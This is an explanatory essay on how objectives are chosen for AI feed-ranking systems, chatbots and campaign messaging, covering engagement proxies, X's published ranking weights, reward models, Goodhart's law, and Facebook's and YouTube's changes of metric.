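# Choosing what AI systems optimise for on social media and in political campaigns

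## How an AI system is given its objective

Social media companies use AI systems to choose which posts each user sees, and political campaigns use them to write messages and pick the voters who receive them. Each system has an objective, which is the quantity its builders design or train it to increase. On a social platform, the objective is usually a measure of engagement, meaning recorded activity such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. In a campaign, it may be the number of voters who move towards a candidate. People choose the objective before training starts, and the system then makes millions or billions of small decisions to increase it, which nobody reviews individually.

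Social media companies earn money when people spend time on their services, and critics argue that feeds built for engagement harm some users. In politics, the dispute is over whether AI should persuade voters or inform them. Both disputes are easier to follow if you know which parts of an AI system people set by hand and which parts it learns from data. This division is easiest to see in a social media feed.

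### From a business goal to a score

The software that orders the posts in a feed is called a ranking system or recommender system. It predicts how a user will respond to each available post, turns the predictions into a score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

The company begins with a business goal, which for most large platforms is advertising revenue. A history of feed design published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, cites Mark Zuckerberg's remark that Facebook makes money by selling ads. Keeping distant families and friends in touch was not a viable business on its own. The more time people spend in the app, the more ads the company can show them.

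A ranking system cannot act on "revenue" directly, because it has a fraction of a second to order a few hundred posts and no post carries a revenue figure. Staff therefore choose a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure, such as watch time or the number of comments. The proxy affects which kinds of post rise. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them* (2025), the computer scientist Laura Edelson explains that intense experiences, good or bad, tend to make people stop sooner, so platforms that maximise viewing time, such as YouTube, also tend to recommend calmer material. A platform that maximises comments and shares does not have this reason to recommend calmer material.

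Learning comes in at the next step. The company holds records of past occasions on which it showed a post to a user, and each record notes what the user did. Engineers train a model on these records to predict each response separately: the probability that this user will like this post, the probability that they will comment, and so on. For a single record, let *y* be 1 if the user liked the post and 0 if they did not, and let *p* be the probability that the model gave. A standard measure of the model's error is

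loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

If the user did like the post, a prediction of 0.05 produces a loss of about 3.0 and a prediction of 0.20 a loss of about 1.6. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total loss. The loss depends only on how accurate the predictions are, so it does not favour comments over likes, or favour engagement at all.

That preference comes from the weights, the numbers that say how much each predicted response counts:

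score = Σ (weight of response × predicted probability of response)

Suppose a user has two posts waiting: post A, a political quarrel, and post B, a friend's holiday photo. The model predicts three responses to each. The third is the user telling a survey that the post was "worth my time". The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Like | Comment | "Worth my time" | Score with weights 1, 15, 0 | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 |
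|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A (quarrel) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Post B (photo) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.81 |

With weights of 1, 15 and 0, post A (the quarrel) scores 0.05 + 15 × 0.04 = 0.65 and post B (the photo) scores 0.20 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.35, so the quarrel ranks first. With a weight of 1 on everything, the photo ranks first, by 0.81 to 0.29. Only the weights on comments and on "worth my time" changed. The predictions stayed the same, and no retraining was needed. Staff at Facebook edited that platform's weights on a larger scale in 2018.

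The learned part still matters a great deal because it can pick up patterns that no one wrote down. After X published an earlier version of its code in January 2026, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a notice from a German media research institute, argued that Elon Musk no longer needed programmers to write a political slant into the feed, because it was enough for the model to have learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The researcher was interpreting the design and did not present a measurement of the feed, but the mechanism is plausible. If angry posts draw more replies, an accurate model will predict more replies for them, and a high weight on replies will rank them higher. The feed also produces the records used for later training, so the weights influence what the model sees next.

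### X's published weights

X, formerly Twitter, gives outsiders an unusually direct view of these numbers. In 2023 it became the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. The formula has kept the same structure through several rewrites. In the documentation for its May 2026 release, X describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement. The predictions come from Phoenix, a model based on Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company.

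The fullest release came on 13 August 2026 and included the working weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security news site, lists them:

| Predicted response | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copies the link to share it | 20 |
| Replies, quotes, or sends by direct message | 5 each |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Clicks on the post | 0.4 |
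| Opens an external link | 0.2 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Marks "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

The positive figures match those in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026), which come from a Business Insider reading of the same code.

X's weights, 0.5 for a like and −234 for a report, multiply the probability that a particular viewer will take each action. The number of likes or reports a post already has does not enter the sum. Readers who divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes had therefore misread the weights, and X's engineers added a note the next day to correct them. Reports are, on average, more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so a report needs a very large weight to have a noticeable effect on the score. If a viewer has a 0.05 chance of liking a post and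 a 0.00005 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. If the chance of a report rises to 0.001, the report subtracts 0.234, far more than the like adds.

The weighted sum is also only the middle of the process. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose unnamed author went through the code with the help of AI, traces a single request from start to finish. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, Phoenix makes about sixty predictions for each, fifty posts survive the scoring and the user receives thirty-five. Between the sum and the screen, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* records several adjustments that X's staff wrote by hand:

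- A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and the share never falls below 25%.
- Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow.
- One post from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, if it has had fewer than 1,000 views, can rise to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place.
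- A filter removes some posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian electoral law.

Each of these rules overrides the engagement forecast for a reason that has nothing to do with the forecast.

X did not release the Grok-based tools that predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would use them to evade enforcement, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. Publishing a weight also does not show how it affects the people who use the feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute wrote of the 2023 code that a boost could less than double a post's reach or more than quadruple it, depending on the user and the tweet. Only the company could find out which, provided it had run the test.

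The weights also change over time. In the 2023 release, a like had a weight of 0.5, the same as now, but a reply had 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with had 75, according to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online guide to that code. In October 2026 Musk announced models that better predict viewing time and whether a user finishes reading a post. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that the effect on feeds was still uncertain, and that Musk described the results in terms of "user active seconds". This is a different proxy from replies, but it still measures attention. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* pointed out that a post can hold a reader's attention without being helpful or accurate.

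### The test that decides a launch

Before a company adopts new weights, its staff usually run an A/B test. They assign some users at random to the new version, leave the others on the old one, and compare the two groups on a few chosen measures. If the new version does better, they launch it. These measures are also an objective, and they can lead the company to reject the new weights. For example, a team may add a survey prediction to the score because users say they want it, but the company may drop the change because time in the app fell by half a percent.

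The length of a test matters as much as what it measures. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary drawing on talks with platform designers and product managers, gives the example of a feature that cuts down annoying notifications. Daily minutes may dip at first, which may lead the team to drop the feature, even though over several months it would have left users more satisfied and more likely to stay. To catch such effects, a company needs a long-term holdout, a group of users who go without the change for a year or more. A platform may run thousands of short tests in a year, but most keep no holdout running for longer than a business quarter.

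As an intermediate option, companies can find a short-term measure that reliably predicts a long-term result and test on that. Pinterest, for example, surveys users on whether what they see is inspiring or personally relevant, and uses the answers to evaluate new models before launch. But the institute found that surveys seldom feed into the ranking itself. Surveys take effort to design, the answers are inconsistent, and frequent questions irritate people. Companies get billions of clicks for free, which largely explains why engagement became the default.

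### Chat models and reward models

Developers give a chatbot its objective through training, rather than by writing down a weight for each quality of an answer. They first train a language model to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge and fluency but no particular aim in a conversation. They then train it further to behave in a chosen way, a stage called post-training. One common method uses a second model, called a reward model, to score the chatbot's outputs, and trains the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly.

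To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same question and ask raters which is better. The raters may be paid workers following written instructions, users clicking a thumbs-up, or another AI system applying a list of principles. The reward model learns to give each answer a score *r* such that the gap between scores matches the raters' choices:

probability that raters prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

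If answer 1 scores 2 and answer 2 scores 1, the formula predicts that raters will choose answer 1 about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Or they leave the chatbot unchanged, have it write many answers to each question, and send the user the highest-scoring one.

Anyone can see in X's code that a reply counts ten times as much as a like. In a reward model, a trade-off such as the one between accuracy and friendliness is encoded in millions of learned numbers, which makes it much harder to find, even for the developers. People still determined it indirectly when they chose the raters, wrote the instructions and decided which questions to ask. For some tasks, such as mathematics or programming, developers can skip the raters and reward an answer that passes an automatic check.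 Most of what people discuss with a chatbot about politics or their own lives has no such check.

### What a campaign optimises

A political campaign can use the same method with a different reward. It wants to win, so a natural objective is votes gained per dollar. Because the ballot is secret, the campaign needs a proxy here too, usually a survey. It shows a message to one random group and nothing to another, then asks both groups whom they support. The difference in support is the estimated effect of the message.

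Two hypothetical messages each cost $500 to show to 10,000 voters. An attack on the opponent shifts support by 4 percentage points, or 400 people, which is 0.8 votes per dollar. A side-by-side comparison of the two candidates' tax plans shifts support by 1 point, or 0.2 votes per dollar, but it also enables 800 more people to describe both plans correctly, compared with 50 for the attack. A campaign that wants persuasion, meaning moving people to a side it picked in advance, will send the attack. An organisation that wants education, meaning raising people's knowledge whichever side they then take, would send the comparison, because it produces 1.6 newly informed voters per dollar and the attack produces 0.1.

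With a language model, the campaign can generate thousands of messages instead of two, test a sample, and train a reward model on the measured shifts in support. It can then use the reward model to select the most effective messages or to train the language model to write them. The process accounts for truthfulness only if someone adds it, as a term in the reward or as a check before messages go out.

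### Why a proxy drifts from its goal

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. This is now known as Goodhart's law, usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law applies to all three systems described so far.

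Selection is part of the reason. Suppose that of 100 candidate posts, 90 come from friends and have a comment probability of 0.02, while 10 are quarrels with a probability of 0.05. Among ordinary posts, a comment may well mean that someone enjoyed the post. But a feed that picks the ten posts with the highest comment probability will consist entirely of quarrels. Its comment rate is more than double that of a random selection, so the change looks like a success on the dashboard, even though comments no longer indicate enjoyment. The more strongly a system selects on a proxy, the more its top choices will be cases where the proxy doesn't match the goal. A/B testing has the same problem. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that when a team picks the best performer from a large batch of experiments, it tends to pick one that was also lucky, and so overestimates the gain.

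People also react to the target, so once authors on X know that replies raise their reach, some will write posts designed to provoke replies. A chatbot trained hard against a reward model can drift even if nobody reacts to the target. If raters slightly prefer confident answers, training will exaggerate that preference. In a campaign, a message tuned on surveys taken minutes after people read it may produce a large shift in opinion that fades before polling day.

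Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, measured their values with a standard psychological inventory, and collected both their For You feeds and the posts of the accounts they followed. Infobae's *Por qué el algoritmo del feed muestra publicaciones que chocan* (2026) reports that the values expressed by followed accounts correlated positively with the users' own (0.302), while those in the content the algorithm amplified correlated negatively (−0.150). Likes and reposts mostly went to posts that matched a user's values, whereas replies tended to go to posts that clashed with them, because people reply to what annoys them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X's documentation lists their weight as up to 27 times that of a like (13.5 to 0.5 in the 2023 code).

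The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the reply weight caused the mismatch, but X's own account supports that explanation. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait in the feed and that the company had known it, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). In July 2026 X raised the weight on replies for friends' posts, and Bier said that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The statement 404 Media quotes does not explain how X measured the reduction. Bier also called the change a "15x boost", but the published code adds 15 to the base weight of 5, which makes the reply weight four times the normal one. The increase applies to original posts by people the user follows who also follow the user.

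The invented posts from earlier illustrate the effect of such an edit. This comparison counts only likes and replies, and assumes that the quarrel comes from a stranger and the photo from a mutual friend. Under the 2023 weights, the quarrel scores 0.565 and the photo 0.235. Under the August 2026 weights, with the 25% cut for strangers but without the bonus, the quarrel still leads by 0.169 to 0.150. The bonus raises the photo's score to 0.300, putting it ahead. X achieved this while keeping replies as a proxy, by changing whose replies count.

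### Where people decide

The staff who make such changes also have targets. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that managers at many platforms judge employees by engagement figures and tie promotions and bonuses to their growth. The institute found this pressure strongest where the company sells advertising by the impression or the click. It saw more room for other designs at services such as LinkedIn and the dating app Hinge, which also depend on paying subscribers. Even if a chief executive announces a new goal for the feed, a product manager whose bonus depends on daily minutes has a reason to propose changes that raise daily minutes, choose tests that detect the increase, and stop a test early when minutes are rising. Setting staff targets is therefore part of setting the system's objective, even though the targets aren't written in the code.

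The table lists those decisions for all three kinds of system.

| What people decide | Feed | Chat model | Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Advertising or subscription income | A product that people use and pay for | Winning, or informing voters |
| The proxy | Replies, viewing time, survey answers | Raters' choices between answers | Survey shift per dollar, or quiz scores |
| The data | Which responses to record and predict | Which questions to ask, and who rates | Which voters to survey, and how soon |
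| The trade-offs | The weights | Instructions to raters, size of the penalty for change | How much cost, reach and accuracy count |
| Rules outside the score | Filters, discounts for strangers, legal limits | Requests the model should refuse | Claims the campaign will not make |
| The test | The measure, the length, the size of any holdout | Which evaluations the model must pass | Sample size, and whether to check for fading |
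| The launch | Who can approve or block a change | Who can approve or block a release | Who signs off the text |
| Staff targets | Bonuses for engagement, satisfaction or safety | Targets for usage, quality or safety | Consultants' pay for votes, reach or donations |

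## The case for letting companies optimise for engagement

Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, and there is a serious case for letting them. Nobody has to open YouTube or Instagram, and people have plenty of other ways to spend an evening, so those who keep coming back are probably getting something they value. Economists call this kind of evidence revealed preference, meaning what people's behaviour suggests they want, as opposed to what they say they want (stated preference). Bestseller lists and box-office charts rely on the same idea. A feed can show only a few of the thousands of posts available, so somebody has to choose a rule for picking them. Defenders of engagement think users' own responses make a better rule than the taste of a company's staff.

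### Engagement as a means to retention

Companies have tested engagement ranking on their own users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop with 18 people, including staff of seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept a group of users on a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, for months or years. Those users spent much less time on the service and were less likely to still be using it later. Tom Cunningham, the lead author, estimates that engagement ranking usually increases daily users by 1% to 9% and time spent by at least 10%.

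The published figures mostly measure time spent. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2018, their time fell by 3% within ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In 2020 a similar change cut time by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, averaged over three months. Users in Twitter's chronological group, which the company set up in 2016, saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The evidence on retention comes largely from what platform staff reported at the workshop, and outsiders cannot check it. The ranked feeds in these experiments also used many factors besides predicted engagement, so the results compare a company's whole ranking system with a mostly chronological one and do not isolate the effect of engagement.

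Cunningham mainly argues that platforms want engagement because it leads to retention. Most publicly traded platforms report user numbers to investors every quarter, and he knows of none that reports total engagement. He expects executives to choose more users next year over more clicks this month.

A company can't rank posts directly by retention or revenue, because no single post has a figure for either. Finding the weights that keep people longest would take many large, long experiments, and a company can test only a few combinations. Using records of past behaviour is easier, but heavy users differ from light users in ways that nobody recorded, which biases the estimates. Workshop participants agreed on a rough rule that responses that take more effort, such as writing a long comment or following an author, tend to be better signs that someone will stay.

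Engagement also has a known weakness as a guide to retention, which is that it measures immediate appeal. Cunningham compares it to selling apples by their looks alone. A misleading headline gets the click and then disappoints, so a company that cared only about retention would still want to hold some engaging posts back. He gives the arithmetic for this. Let *a* be the correlation between engagement and retention, *b* the correlation between quality and retention, and *c* the correlation between engagement and quality. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things rise and fall together. If all three quantities are on the same scale, the weights that best predict retention are

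weight on engagement = (*a* − *cb*) / (1 − *c*²)

weight on quality = (*b* − *ca*) / (1 − *c*²)

With the invented values *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = −0.2, the weights are 0.33 for engagement and 0.17 for quality. A purely self-interested company would therefore count quality half as much as engagement, even though a negative *c* means that engaging posts tend to be slightly worse.

Two company experiments fit this account. Facebook switched off some of its quality terms, including penalties for clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos and lost 0.5% of watch time in three weeks. By three months, watch time had risen above that of users without the change. In both cases a two-week test would have led the company to the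 wrong decision by its own standard.

### A free service with rivals

Advertising lets platforms charge users nothing, and a recent antitrust case produced unusually good evidence of what users think of that arrangement. The Federal Trade Commission, the US competition regulator, had accused Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of holding an illegal monopoly. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the company. He found that people dislike ads only mildly. Facebook users who saw none spent just 7% more time there. Meta also sells ad-free versions of its apps, as European regulators require, for €5.99 a month on the web and €7.99 on phones, and fewer than one user in 10,000 has bought one. But these are the same apps without the ads, so the sales don't measure what people might pay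 for a feed with a different objective.

Boasberg also had evidence on whether users' behaviour matches what they say they want. In surveys, users say they want more posts from friends. But when Facebook showed some users 20% more friends' content and others 20% less, time on the service hardly changed in either group. Instagram withheld Reels, its short videos from strangers, from a control group. The users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time in the app and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Boasberg described Meta as "a profit-maximizing corporation giving its customers what they want".

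The Reels result is the stronger of the two. Friends' original posts now make up under 15% of what Facebook users see in the main feed, so a 20% change would alter fewer than three posts in every hundred. Boasberg was deciding whether Meta had a monopoly, so he did not need to ask whether the extra time did users any good. An audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm found that users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

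The same case supports the argument from competition. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed built almost entirely on predicted interest. Meta responded by adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, although Reels carry fewer ads and cost it revenue in the short term. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Meta was spending about $4 billion a year on Reels. It also describes an experiment in which Meta paid 6,000 people $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and the largest share of that time went to YouTube. *Key Excerpts* (Lima-Strong, 2025) quotes Boasberg's finding that when TikTok briefly went offline in the United States, Facebook gained the greatest share of the time people moved to other apps, followed by Instagram and then YouTube.

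A company that adopted a less engaging feed on its own would therefore probably lose users to its rivals, and those users would get the kind of feed it had tried to spare them. This is a good reason for one company not to act alone, but a much weaker reason to oppose a rule that binds all companies.

### Ranking as a trade between goals

Some platform staff deny that they optimise for engagement, or at least that they do so single-mindedly. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, published on Lawfare, a legal and policy site. Three of the four authors worked for Meta at the time and the fourth was a doctoral student. Meta also gives Lawfare money, although the authors say the essay went through the site's usual process.

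They find drawbacks in every option. Engagement is a direct signal of interest, but it favours creators who are already popular and can reward sensational posts. Surveys can reveal that people regret what they clicked on, but few people respond, and the company has to guess everyone else's answers. Ranking by topic helps unknown creators find an audience, but may keep showing baby videos to parents who have lost interest in them. Human editors bring judgment, but nobody has found a way for them to cover billions of posts, and people disagree about who counts as an expert. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most often and makes it harder to demote harmful posts. Before Instagram ranked its feed, they write, people missed 70% of the posts in it, including almost half of those from their close connections.

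Instagram therefore combines the methods differently in different parts of the app. Stories favour close friends, the Explore page gives more weight to general popularity, and Reels rely partly on surveys about whether a video was entertaining. If surveys show that people who click on clickbait don't think it was worthwhile, the company can use the results to correct the engagement forecast. Arcamona and colleagues argue persuasively that every ranking rule gives something up, but I find their claim that Instagram does not aim to keep people on the app for as long as possible less convincing. In a ruling in Meta's favour, Boasberg found that the company's goal was to get users to spend as much time as possible on its apps.

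Both statements could be true at different levels of the company. Cunningham and colleagues separate four kinds of objective: company-wide goals such as daily users and revenue, team goals measured over six to twelve months, the measures that decide a launch after a week or two, and the weights in the ranking formula. A company can include survey answers and quality scores in the formula and still judge the result by time spent and user numbers. The Lawfare essay describes the formula in some detail but includes little about the goals and launch measures above it.

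### How YouTube changed its metric

Companies have also replaced their proxies without any law requiring it. YouTube once filled its homepage with the most popular videos, but not many people watched them there. It moved to personal recommendations based on clicks, and in 2011 its staff noticed that a click didn't mean that anyone had watched the video. YouTube's account of the system gives the example of someone who wants highlights from Wimbledon and keeps landing on videos of people in their bedrooms talking about the match. The system counted each of those clicks as a success. In 2012 the company added watch time to the system, and views immediately dropped by 20%. It kept the change and reported that retention rose in the long run.

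Creators adjusted too, some by making their videos longer to collect more watch time. In a post to creators, YouTube warned that this might not work, because a sketch that drags on loses its audience.

YouTube then decided that watch time was also too crude, since people sometimes stay up late watching things they later regret. It began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos with four or five stars, which it called "valued watchtime". Few people answer, so a model predicts the ratings that everyone else would have given. Staff keep some real answers out of the training data to check the predictions. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was still deciding how a related measure, "quality watch time", would work. It was intended to please advertisers and blunt the criticism that YouTube was addictive. The choice of measure mattered inside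 the company because YouTube uses such metrics to set staff pay as well as to build its recommendation software.

Today YouTube designs its system to help viewers find videos they want and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. According to PPC Land, YouTube director Beaupré says the importance of each signal varies by person and device, so watch time may count for more on a television and a like for more on a phone.

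This history is the best example for people who think companies can be trusted to correct themselves. In 2012, YouTube accepted a visible loss for a gain that took longer to appear. However, most of the evidence for the gain comes from YouTube, and the company does not publish how much weight it gives predicted star ratings relative to minutes watched.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

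Facebook's change of objective in 2018 is better documented, because Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal papers about it in 2021. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Facebook was alarmed in late 2017 that people were commenting, liking and resharing less. That December it drew up a plan to rank the feed by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). In January, Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, publicly announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would favour posts that start conversations between people who care about each other. Mark Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for well-being than contact with friends, and said he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall.

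Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, working from the leaked papers for the Wall Street Journal, set out the points that Facebook used to measure MSI:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before any multiplier, a post with 600 likes earns 600 points, while a post with 100 likes and 20 long, furious comments earns 700. The emoji figure was older than MSI. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, found that Facebook had counted every reaction, including the angry face, as five likes since 2017. According to Nieman Lab (2021), Facebook reasoned that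 a reaction showed the post had made a stronger emotional impression.

On 31 January 2018, in its results for the previous quarter, Facebook (2018) announced that it had cut the time people spent there by about 50 million hours a day. MSI did not cause the reduction, which came before the January change and which Zuckerberg linked to showing fewer viral videos. WGBH (2018) put it at roughly 5% of total time, and noted that daily users rose from 1.37 billion to 1.40 billion over the same period. Fifty million hours is about two minutes a day for each of those users. Advertising revenue for the quarter was 48% higher than a year earlier.

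The company's tests of MSI itself, in August 2018, had similar results. Users spent less time on Facebook, comments declined more slowly than before, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz conclude that MSI worked as a business decision, and it fits Cunningham's account well, since Facebook traded time spent for daily users. MSI did much less for the aim Zuckerberg had announced. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users with the recent MSI changes and a group that had gone without them for six months. In another test, the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating went up by 0.5%.

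Facebook's researchers soon warned that the change was making posts on the platform angrier. Publishers and political parties had learned that outrage earned comments and reshares, and the researchers found that misinformation and violent content were far too common among reshared posts. In April 2019 two researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents did best. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He had an interest in the matter because BuzzFeed had lost traffic, but Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously enough to repeat it in a memo.

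They also proposed reducing the extra credit that the formula gave to posts it predicted people would comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that doing this for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those topics in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend it. She wrote to colleagues that he was willing to test the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In August 2021 the company announced wider tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice-president of engineering, said that for sensitive subjects the drawbacks of engagement metrics had come to outweigh the benefits. A spokesman denied that a ranking change could be the source of the world's divisions, which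 in the United States began growing decades before Facebook existed.

### Harm to people outside the bargain

Defenders of engagement describe a bargain in which users give their attention, advertisers pay for it and the company provides a free service. The main objection is that harms can fall on people outside the bargain, whose clicks the company does not count. For example, a Polish voter who has never had a Facebook account still has to live with the political parties that Facebook's formula rewarded.

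Defenders reply, with good evidence, that companies already limit engagement when it threatens retention or their reputation. YouTube says that many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules, so every view of one costs it revenue. In 2019 it began to demote such videos, and the time Americans spent watching them through recommendations, when they didn't subscribe to the channel, fell by 70%. Facebook and YouTube both demoted clickbait or tabloid material and kept more users as a result. When posts that harm outsiders also annoy users, the company and the public both benefit from limiting them.

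Clickbait drives users away from a platform, but Cunningham himself finds that demoting "sensitive" content, such as abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship, often does too, because some people come back for it. In the arithmetic above, suppose that *b* now measures the link between a post's decency and retention, and is −0.1 instead of 0.1. The weight on decency becomes −0.04, so a company that cared only about retention would prefer the less decent of two equally engaging posts.

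YouTube and Facebook disagree about whether borderline content is more engaging. YouTube says it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and points out that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than other videos. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Views per video and people's responses to a post they have already seen are different measures, so each company may be right about its own.

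A/B tests can also miss the harm. If a new formula leads a Polish party to make 80% of its posts negative, both groups in the test see the same angrier party, and the test records little or no difference between them. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that publishers react to ranking changes in ways that tests on individual users miss, so a null result doesn't mean that a platform has no effect on society. Facebook's researchers learned about the Polish parties by asking them.

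That leaves reputation, which protects outsiders only to the extent that somebody can penalise the company for harming them. In March 2026 the BBC reported the accounts of a dozen whistleblowers and insiders, who said that Meta had told engineers to allow more borderline content to compete with TikTok (Lapienyte, 2026, *How Meta and TikTok turn user rage into revenue*). One engineer recalled the explanation as "because the stock price is down", according to the BBC report as republished by MyJoyOnline. A TikTok employee showed the BBC evidence that managers had told staff to prioritise several cases involving politicians over reports of harmful posts featuring children, to stay on good terms with people who could threaten the company with regulation or a ban. Both companies denied wrongdoing. If the employee's account is accurate, TikTok was protecting its reputation as the reply predicts,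 and the children came second because they had no such power over it.

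## The case for optimising for what users say they want

Many people say after an hour of scrolling that they wanted to scroll less. Defenders of optimising for engagement treat the hour itself as evidence of what the user wanted, while others argue that a feed should aim for what users say they want on reflection. Some people who hold this second view add that users should set the objective themselves. That is a separate demand, because a company could train everyone's feed on survey answers without letting anyone adjust it, and users who can adjust their feeds may still do so on impulse.

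### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) put this view in mathematical form in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They argue that even a platform that aims only to make its users happy will go wrong if it assumes that people want whatever they consume. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

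The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a planning self. A visit to the app works like this:

1. The planning self decides whether to open the app, and does so only if it expects the visit as a whole to be worthwhile.
2. Each post has an average value *v* to the planning self and costs it *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
3. After each post, the planning self is still interested with probability *q*. Once it loses interest, further posts are worth nothing to it but still cost *W* each.
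4. After each post, the impulsive self wants another with probability *p*. If it does, the user carries on, whatever the planning self would prefer.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *q* the content's span and *p* its "moreishness", the quality that makes people reach for one more crisp. A session has a part that the user wants, which lasts 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average, and an unwanted tail of *p*/(1 − *p*) posts. Adding them up gives

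session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If welfare would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The platform can measure session length but cannot measure welfare directly.

The table applies the formulas to five invented feeds, with *W* set to 1.

| Feed | *v* | *q* | *p* | Posts per session | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
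| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 1.5 | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Harder to put down | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| Harder still | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| Slow to reach the point | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 4 |

Initially, the user wants ten posts, each worth 0.5 more than the alternative, so the visit is worth 5. Raising *p* to 0.75 adds three posts that the user doesn't want. Each lowers the visit's value by 1, so welfare drops to 2. In an A/B test, this feed looks as good as the one that is interesting for longer, because both raise the average session from 10 posts to 13. If the company keeps raising *p*, sessions grow to 15 posts and the visit is worth nothing. Any further increase makes the user quit. The company would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse without warning, which is how Kleinberg and colleagues explain heavy users who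 suddenly delete their accounts.

They prove that the most engaging feed can be worse for the user than another available feed in only two ways. Either it is more moreish, or it holds people's interest for longer while giving them less per post. The last row of the table shows the second case with users who don't act on impulse. An example is a repair tutorial that a creator has cut into a dozen parts when one short video would have done.

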